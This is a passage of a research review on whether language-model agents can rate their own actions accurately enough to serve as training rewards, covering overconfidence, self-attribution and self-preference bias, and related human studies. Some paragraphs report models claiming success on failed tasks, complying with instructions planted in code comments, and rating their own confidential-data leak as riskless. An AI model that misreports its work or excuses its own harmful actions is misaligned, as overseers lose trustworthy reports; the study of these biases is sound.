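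For training, the correction can go directly into the policy update. The update is the average of ∇log π(a | s) · f over the unchecked attempts plus the average of ∇log π(a | s) · (Y − f) over the checked ones. In expectation, the terms containing f cancel, leaving the update that outcomes alone would give. This removes the need for a separate correction for each road, but the correction term can still be very noisy.

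If the ratings are pass or fail, the rater's error rates can provide the correction instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) derives an unbiased reward from the rates at which a checker passes failed attempts and rejects successful ones. If 70% of attempts succeed, and a rater passes 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, it passes 72% of attempts overall. Counting each pass as 1.17 and each fail as −0.5 brings the average back to 0.70. The error rates still have to come from checked outcomes or another source of evidence. If the rater makes more mistakes on one road than the other, a single pair of rates won't correct the comparison between them.

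Error rates measured at the start of training may also become outdated, because training favours actions with high ratings, including those that the rater overestimates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that rates proposals before testing them. It writes the true average gain as the predicted gain plus the average prediction error, which has the same form as the correction above. The system periodically carries out some of the current model's highly rated proposals and adds the results to the records that the predictor uses, rather than applying the correction directly. Testing highly rated proposals is a good way to find overestimates, but they aren't a random sample, so their average error can't be used to correct the average for all proposals.

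### How much weight a rating deserves

When both a rating and some outcomes are available for an action, a simple option is to take their weighted average. *Agent Q* (2024), an early system for training web agents, combined results from a search over possible actions with a language model's critique of those actions. A fixed mixture of this kind is

estimate = (1 − w) · average result + w · rating

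The rating makes the estimate less dependent on a few lucky or unlucky attempts. But if the weight w stays fixed, the rater's errors continue to bias the estimate however much evidence the search collects. Suppose route A has an action value of 0.9 and the rater gives it 0.6. With w = 0.5, the estimate settles at 0.75. Now suppose the rater gives A 0.4 and gives 0.9 to route B, whose action value is only 0.5. The estimates settle at 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so the agent permanently prefers the worse route.

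The best weight therefore depends on the number of results. If the rating is off by b and the average of n results has variance σ²/n, the mean squared error of the mixture is

w² · b² + (1 − w)² · σ²/n

It is smallest when

w = κ/(n + κ), with κ = σ²/b²

For route A, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A rating that is off by 0.3 gives κ = 1, so it should get as much weight as one trip. After nine trips, its best weight is 10%. A rating that is off by 0.1 gives κ = 9, so it should get as much weight as all nine trips together. The formula assumes that the rater hasn't seen these results. If it has, the mixture counts the same evidence twice.

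*AgentEvolver*'s results fit this pattern, since a heavy weight on labels helped early in training and hurt later. RetroAgent's bonus also shrinks as the success rate rises, but it isn't adjusted for the measured accuracy of the ratings.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a weighting rule called evidence-calibrated policy optimisation (ECPO). It adjusts step-level credit computed from outcomes rather than self-ratings, but it addresses the same problem of combining a few results with a more stable estimate. In the paper's example, an agent encounters the same situation in eight attempts. It takes one action seven times and succeeds six times, and takes another action once and succeeds. GiGPO compares individual results, so it gives the single success a credit of +0.38, while the seven uses of the common action average −0.05.

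ECPO moves each action's average result towards the average for the situation:

(n · action's average + κ · situation's average)/(n + κ)

With κ = 2, the rare action's estimated success rate falls from 100% to 92%, while the common action's barely changes. The code then divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted estimates, which largely undoes the correction. If successes count as 1 and failures as 0, the rare action gets +1.34, more than it got from GiGPO.

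A second part of ECPO removes most of that credit by multiplying it by a weight. The weight is the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains, reduced when there are few attempts. In this example, the choice explains only 2% of the variation, so the rare action's credit falls to about +0.03. When the agent tries only one action in a situation, the weight is zero and training uses the credit for the whole attempt.

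With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised success over GiGPO from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points, smaller than the variation between runs. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, adjusting the averages alone gave 89.8% and weighting by explained variation alone gave 89.6%. Adjusting the averages may have helped because ECPO gives every use of an action in a situation the same credit, which averages out some of the luck.

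The same formula could combine self-ratings with outcomes if each action's rating replaced the situation's average. The agent would then rely on the rating for actions it had rarely tried and on outcomes for actions it had tried often. Choosing κ would require an estimate of how far the ratings typically are from the true action values, and a rater's high stated confidence doesn't provide that estimate.

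## How accurately can a model judge its own actions?

To measure directly how far ratings are from true action values, researchers would have to return an agent to the same step many times and count how often it goes on to succeed. For coding agents, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that a feasible number of replays does not give a usable measurement of a single step. Most studies therefore test something easier, such as whether a model can tell if an attempt succeeded or whether it can find mistakes that human experts have marked.

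### Reviewing a finished attempt

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three coding models attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In a separate run, each model estimated the probability that its attempt had succeeded. It could read the task, the patch and the changed code, but it couldn't run the tests. In one variation, the model made its estimate before any attempt, and in another, it searched the patch for bugs before making its estimate.

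The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Estimate made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After reading the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
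| After searching the patch for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After an ordinary review, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 34 to 55 points, a gap Kaddour and colleagues call overconfidence. It does less harm in training than one might expect from its size, because a group baseline removes any error shared by all attempts at a task. If every attempt in a group is rated 40 points too high, the differences between their ratings stay the same.

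The low AUROC is a bigger problem, because a rating that barely separates successes from failures can't be used to choose which attempts to reinforce in training. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's ordinary review runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its ratings may contain some information or none.

Correcting the overconfidence is comparatively easy. Statistically rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates to about 1 point, whereas the search for bugs left it at 30 points. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. The search for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches. It lowered Claude's by 16 points for bad patches and 8 points for good ones. That would be an improvement in judgement, but the difference could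 be due to chance.

Reading the patch didn't make the estimates more informative. Estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, though the difference was again within the margin of error. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that it might not know the exact setting the browser engine expects. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

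Estimates made during an attempt changed more, but the changes were no more useful. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%. It fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed. If training had rewarded the agent for changes in these estimates, it would have penalised the successful attempts more than the failed ones.

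Models also overestimate their success outside programming. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot and reported when they had finished a task. Every model that failed any trials reported success in at least some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial.

Self-review can work much better on simpler tasks. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a patch in a single step with the relevant files supplied. Ratings made in a fresh conversation separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Self-attribution bias reduced this to around 0.9 when the model rated the patch in the same conversation where it wrote it.

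### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can learn to predict its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state, with each action, the probability that the attempt would succeed, rewarding estimates close to the eventual result. On recorded attempts, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld (a set of text adventures), and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop.

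Much of that improvement doesn't require judging the actions. A predictor given only the step number and reply length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same three benchmarks, probably because failed attempts tend to run longer. When Hathidara removed the influence of those two factors, the trained model's estimates still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's estimates fell to about 0.5.

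In live training on ALFWorld, the average gap between stated and actual success rates shrank from 42 points to under 12. The agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

GRPO needs the second ability, because a rating that reflects only a task's difficulty cancels out when GRPO compares attempts at that task. This limits what we can conclude from a related result for RePro. Ma and colleagues report that training made the agent's mid-task estimates much better at separating attempts that eventually succeed from those that fail. Part of that improvement could come from recognising hard tasks, unless they compared only attempts at the same task.

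A model's stated confidence may also omit information that its internal activity contains. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used models' internal representations to predict whether agents working with Bash, SQL and Python would succeed. These predictions were consistently more accurate than ones based on the generated text. The models may still be unable to report this information if asked, since a predictor fitted to known outcomes can pick up patterns that the model itself doesn't use.

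### Finding the wrong step

Some of the best evidence on how well models judge individual steps comes from mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect. The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps without seeing the experts' verdicts.

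Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of incorrect steps it caught. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%, while guessing would score 50%. The two weaker models were too lenient. Their published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of the correct steps but caught only 44% of the incorrect ones, and that GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and caught 14%.

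Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. Many of the training experiments described earlier used models of this family and size as agents, and in RePro they also rated their own attempts. Shopping on WebShop is far easier than an olympiad proof, so their ratings there may be much more accurate. But the result is a reason to measure a small model's accuracy before relying on its ratings.

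Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three authors solved problems with how well they marked their own solutions. The share of steps they marked correctly was higher than the share they wrote correctly on all but a few problems. This shows only that self-review was better than approving every step, not that checking is easier than solving. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a model that approves every step also marks 60% correctly.

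How a model is asked to find mistakes affects its accuracy. When asked to name the first mistake, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. This rose to 76.7% when it marked every step and the experimenters took the first one it rejected as its answer. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy from 52.5% to 66.1%. Marking every step helped weaker models less reliably, and made some of them worse at separating flawed solutions from sound ones.

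*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that similar marks for agents' attempts are expensive because an expert has to locate the decisive mistake. One set of such marks is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it introduced the error that led to it. Step-level credit requires the exact step, which a rater can get wrong even after identifying the right agent. For coding agents, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* found that methods that assign credit from the record of an attempt, without replaying it, rely heavily on what happened after the step.

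### What has changed since 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. According to Kaddour and colleagues, the models struggled to correct themselves, and their performance often got worse.

Later work showed that part of the problem was a failure to look again. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning. The test placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then checked whether the model still reached the correct answer. Tsui measured the difference as

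blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

The average was 64.5%, so the models corrected their "own" mistakes only about a third as often as they corrected the same mistakes for a user. They therefore knew enough to correct many of the mistakes they didn't correct.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of mistakes in its own reply, compared with 87% when the experimenter added "Wait" and 84% with reasoning mode on. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none. Their training data contains many examples of a model noticing and correcting a mistake, which are almost absent from the data for ordinary chat models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced its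 blind spot by 76%.

The strong version of the 2023 finding is out of date, because models that reason at length do correct their own mistakes, and the best of them catch most errors in difficult proofs. Tsui's figure also isn't an error rate for self-ratings, since the test measures whether a model corrects a mistake unprompted, while a rater has been told to judge. But the progress doesn't extend to every kind of task. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, recent models explicitly asked to judge patches still accepted most of the failed ones.

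Whether checking is easier than generating also depends on what the check requires. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes some experiments where models were better at checking answers than producing them, some where they were equally good at both, and some where they were worse at checking. In one of the studies it covers, Qwen-2 showed no gap on factual questions. A proof contains much of what a reader needs to check it, but a model that doesn't know a fact gains little from reading its own answer about it.

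### Choosing what looks best

An agent can overrate its actions without favouring its own work at all. Suppose that route A and route B are both worth 0.7. The agent's estimate of each is correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes the route with the higher estimate. The higher of two estimates X and Y is their average plus half the distance between them:

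max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

Suppose two routes are each worth 0.7, and an agent's estimates of them, X and Y, have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent chooses the route with the higher estimate, which equals the midpoint of X and Y plus half the size of their difference. The midpoint is 0.7 on average. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √2, or 0.141, and its average size is √(2/π) times that, or 0.113. Half of this is 0.056, so the agent values the chosen route at 0.756 on average, although it is worth 0.7. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because the agent tends to choose the route it happens to overestimate.

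James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It grows with the number of options. With ten equally good routes and the same errors, the chosen one would look worth 0.854. It shrinks when one option is clearly better. If the true values differ by δ and the difference between the two errors has standard deviation s, the average excess is

s · φ(δ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For routes worth 0.9 and 0.5, the excess is only 0.001 with the errors above. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, it rises to 0.11. The curse therefore matters most when the agent judges poorly or when its options are close, and close options are also where training most needs a fine distinction.

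A rating made after the action is too high by the same amount if it relies on the impression that led to the choice. In the first example, it averages 0.756 even if the agent reports that impression accurately. A second rating based on fresh evidence, with errors independent of the first rating's, averages 0.7.

Reinforcement learning researchers have used this remedy since Hado van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010. Ordinary Q-learning picks the next action with the highest estimated value and uses that same estimate as the action's value, so it tends to learn values that are too high. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience, and uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value.

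Selection can't be the main reason for the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. The models they tested were about as overconfident before the attempt as afterwards, except Gemini, which was more overconfident before. The agent hadn't yet chosen a patch before the attempt, so that choice couldn't have inflated those estimates.

### When the rater shares the mistake

A second rating from the same model is rarely independent. If the agent takes route A because it wrongly believes that a bridge on route B is closed, a rater with the same belief will approve the choice. The record of the trip contains no evidence against that belief, because the agent never saw the bridge.

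How much of the excess a rater inherits depends on the correlation ρ between its errors and the agent's. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviations σ_rater and σ_agent, then

inherited excess = ρ · (σ_rater / σ_agent) · original excess

If the errors are equally large, the rater overvalues the chosen route by the full 0.056 when the correlation is 1. When the correlation is 0.5, the excess is 0.028, so the rater values the route at 0.728. There is no excess when the correlation is 0.

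Averaging many ratings from the same model doesn't reduce their expected excess, because it is the same for every rating. Averaging removes only the error that varies between ratings. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B mark steps with little reasoning and took a majority vote over up to 16 answers. The vote was hardly better than a single answer, while letting the model reason longer raised its score considerably. They suggest that checking is a sequential task that needs time, but voting would also help little if the answers shared the same errors.

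A good rater can also lose much of its benefit if it shares the agent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose 70% of attempts succeed, and a rater accepts every success and catches 80% of failures. About 92% of the attempts it accepts are then successes. If half of the failures come from beliefs the rater shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 80% of the rest, that share drops to about 80%.

Tsui's results suggest that such errors are common. Besides planted mistakes, the study used errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Even when these errors were disguised as part of a user's message, the model that had made them caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The model may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest as mistakes, which would also explain why it made them.

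Using a different model reduces the correlation but may not remove it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models' predictions before the attempts agreed on 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Since Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, nearly all of them must have predicted success. This shows that the models all tend to be optimistic, but not that they had the same false beliefs about particular bugs. When they searched for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

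A rater can also pick up errors from the record. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a model's score for a piece of work shifts when the prompt contains an earlier score. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning reduced the shift in the case tested. If a retrospective rater sees the agent's online ratings, its own ratings are therefore not independent of them. RePro strengthens this dependence by rewarding agreement between the two sets of ratings.

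### Ratings that follow the result

Outcome bias is easiest to demonstrate when the judge already knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and prolong his life, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating of the same decision by 0.70.

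The students knew the probabilities, so the result gave them no new information about whether the operation was a reasonable gamble. Across the study, participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgements, but outcomes did affect their own ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.26 when the last sentence of the case described a good outcome and 5.25 when it described a bad one.

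Baron and Hershey stress that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know the odds or doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A rater of an agent's attempt is usually in this position. Suppose the rater estimates that route A is on time 90% of the time, and that this estimate deserves as much weight as nine observed trips. One late trip should lower the estimate to 81%, one on-time trip should raise it to 91%, and any larger change is outcome bias.

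Language models may be less prone than people to a related error, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overstate how predictable an event was after it has happened. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated how likely each sequel was. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that the sequel had occurred and asked them to ignore this and estimate its probability from the situation alone. All four gave slightly lower probabilities when they knew the outcome, the opposite of hindsight bias. When Claude was told the outcome but not asked to ignore it, its estimates were 3.9 points higher than when it was asked to.

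But a model can estimate the odds fairly and still judge a decision by its result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar fault, fallacy oversight, among the known biases in model judges. A judge with this bias ignores mistakes in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

The closest test on agents is *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), in which language models scored records of agents' attempts. In the relevant comparison, both judges responded more to the outcome than to evidence about how the agent had worked. When the judges weren't shown the outcome, scores from four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no detectable information beyond the outcome and the cost of the attempt, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did. The judges' response to the outcome may have been partly justified, since they weren't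 given the odds. A direct test would give the model the odds, as Baron and Hershey did with their students, and change only the outcome.

Outcome bias is less likely than a shared false belief to teach the agent the wrong action. In the extreme case, a rater labels the choice of road GOOD after every on-time trip and BAD after every late one. With the original on-time rates, route A gets GOOD 90% of the time and route B 50%, so over many trips the ratings still favour the better road. But these ratings only repeat the outcome, luck included, so adding them to the outcome reward gives luck more weight, although the ratings were meant to reduce its influence.

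## Does a model rate an action higher because it chose it?

Self-attribution bias makes a rating depend on who seems to have taken the action. A false belief can also distort ratings, but it does so regardless of who acted. For example, a rater that wrongly believes the bridge on route B is closed will approve of route A whoever drove it. To measure self-attribution bias, an experimenter has to keep the action the same and change only its apparent author.

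### One patch, two conversations

Khullar and colleagues tested this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the user's message at the start of a new conversation contains the action, and the model rates it. In a second version, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In a third, the model writes the action and rates it in the same reply.

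The clearest results come from code, because tests show which patches work. The models wrote patches for real software issues that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve. The AUROC of the ratings was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply.

Out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings put 8 or 11 in the wrong order instead of 1, because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

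Suppose the ratings of passing patches and of failing patches are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. If passing patches average 8 and failing ones 3, the AUROC is 0.99. If the averages rise to 8.4 and 5.8, it falls to 0.89.

It isn't entirely clear which model's ratings the published numbers describe. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but the plot's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches. Either way, the numbers seem to come from one model, not an average over all ten.

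The bias also affected judgements of risk. The experimenters planted requests for unsafe practices, such as insecure shell commands, in code comments disguised as maintainers' notes, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulated office where the model could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the same leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

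Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated harmful code did not consistently reduce the bias, though the bias weakened in some cases. Khullar and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes the conversation less like one the model would have produced itself.

Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the experimenters told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't say who had. A model's average ratings in these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point.

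By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that a one-line statement of identity had a large effect. GPT-4o had to assign either its own name or Gemini's to positive and negative words. With no statement of identity, it favoured GPT on 53% of the words, close to chance. This rose to 94% when it was told that it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when it was told that it was Gemini. But the test measures attitudes to a name, and a model that associates its name with good things could still judge a patch labelled as its own much like any other.

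### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate each other's patches. When another model's patch appeared as the rater's own earlier reply, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The inflated ratings were concentrated in cases where the rater had actually written the patch. This rules out the explanation that models are more lenient whenever they are asked for a rating in a follow-up question, since they would then be more lenient toward anyone's patch.

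Developers often test a rater on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. On such a set, asking for a rating at the end of the agent's own conversation looks as accurate as asking in a new one. In the example above, a developer could reject every patch rated below 5.5, expecting to catch 95% of the failing ones. But when the agent rates its own patches, the failing ones average 5.8, and the same cut-off catches only 42% of them.

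The pattern doesn't always hold. In one set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, the experimenters prepared all the actions in advance. Risk ratings still fell when these actions appeared as the model's own. But seven of the ten models rated prepared essays on ethical dilemmas as more harmful, on average, when the essays appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B's average harm rating rose by 2.4 points.

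Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. They did not study agents that work over many turns, or long records that the software has condensed. They had few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful without being steered into it. Only the patches came with an independent check of quality, so in the other settings it is unclear which rating was more accurate when they differed. They also left out cases in which the model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one.

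The bias probably doesn't explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because their models reviewed each patch in a separate run. Rating actions in a new conversation can therefore remove this bias and still leave large errors.

### Choosing between its own answer and another's

Self-preference bias concerns comparisons between different pieces of work. A judge that prefers its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. Early studies often couldn't separate these explanations because they used tasks with no answer key, such as summarising news. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. But this could also happen if a model writes in a style it considers good, then both favours and recognises its text because of that style.

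In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. The stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were right. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

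Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 95. If it also chooses its own answer in 4 of the other 5, it is right 96% of the time when it chooses its own answer, even though it chooses its own answer 80% of the time when that answer is wrong.

The same arithmetic helps to explain an apparent contradiction about size. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to favour their own wrong answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the share of votes a model gave itself with the share it received from a panel of three other models. The excess was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. An excess of this kind has two parts:

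excess = (1 − p) · u − p · (1 − v)

Here p is the share of comparisons the judge deserves to win, u is the probability that it votes for itself when it deserves to lose, and v is the probability that it votes for itself when it deserves to win. A strong model with p = 0.9, u = 0.6 and v = 0.95 has an excess of 1.5 points. A weak model with p = 0.3, u = 0.5 and v = 0.6 has an excess of 23 points, although it is less likely to favour its own inferior answers. When an agent rates its own work, u matters most because it measures how often the agent approves bad work.

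Part of the preference depends on style. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B in *Beyond the Surface* fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

### Bias or guesswork?

A model that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer. If it then votes at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself at all. In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They kept the problem and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. Self-preference is then the difference

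P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

They reran four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news-summary task from the 2024 study, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own weaker summary than for another model's.

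The remaining preference for a model's own answers is concentrated in certain models and tasks. On mathematics problems, the average reduction was 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for someone else's. That gap comes from only 20 problems, but the same model also had gaps of 19 points on factual questions and 10 on programming. Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, had a gap of −5 points in mathematics. Negative gaps count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average. Counting them as exactly 100% would lower the overall average reduction from 89.6% to about 85%.

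The control depends on the two inferior answers being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, or that came from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent but noisier. For open-ended tasks, other language models judged which answer was better, so their errors could affect the results.

The 89.6% figure concerns why judges vote for their own bad answers, not how often they do. An agent's training suffers whether its rater approves a bad action out of self-preference or because it can't tell that the action is bad. But hiding the author can correct only the errors that depend on authorship. The rest require a more capable rater or outside evidence.

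This distinction may also explain conflicting results about reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before voting. Roytburg and colleagues, using the new control, found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned. Reasoning could make a judge more accurate about everyone's answers without reducing its bias towards its own.

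### Criteria that a program can check

Many raters go through a list of criteria and mark each one as met or not, rather than comparing two answers. This leaves less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models with criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

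On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B. On an instruction-following test, eleven of the twelve models had ratios above 1, but only two of those were clearly above 1. GPT-5 still judged 97% of all the programming criteria correctly, so its error rate for other models' code was low, and even a moderate error rate for its own code produces a large ratio.

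A strong model's mistakes might be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve models had judged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio dropped to 1.1 among the hardest outputs, so difficulty may explain much of its bias on those outputs.

The grouping can't identify problems that GPT-5 in particular misreads, both when writing code and when judging it, so repeated mistakes could account for a large share of the ratio of 20. Roytburg and colleagues' control would help, especially if the replacement code failed for the same reason.

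On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on criteria that people can reasonably dispute, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than its general leniency would predict. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference judgments came from a majority vote of five models. The two Llama 4 models were less likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, so self-preference isn't inevitable.

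On the instruction-following test, self-preference was much weaker when judges used lists of criteria than when they made head-to-head comparisons. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it further but did not remove it.

### People and the options they chose

Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people for decades. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), students chose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with good and bad features. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, they had to say which features belonged to which option. They attributed more of the good features to the option they had chosen, both correctly and incorrectly. In some scenarios, they also attributed good features to it that neither option had. The bias was stronger for good features than for bad ones.

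This choice-supportive memory seems robust, since every study of such misattributions that tested for the effect found it, according to the review *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*. What people believe they chose can matter more than what they actually chose. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely told participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected, and their memories favoured that option. In Khullar and colleagues' models, a statement of authorship hardly affected ratings, but real authorship combined with the right place in the conversation did. The resemblance between the human and machine biases is therefore no evidence of a common cause.

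It is harder to show that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, from 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change.

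Their argument starts from the fact that ratings are imprecise. A person may rate two items 7 but like one more, and their choice between the two shows which. Suppose that true liking varies between items with a standard deviation of 2, that each rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that both are normally distributed. The true liking for two equally rated items then differs by about 1 point on average. If the person always chooses the item they truly prefer and then rates both again, the random errors will be new, so the chosen item will be rated about 1 point higher on average even if their liking for both items hasn't changed.

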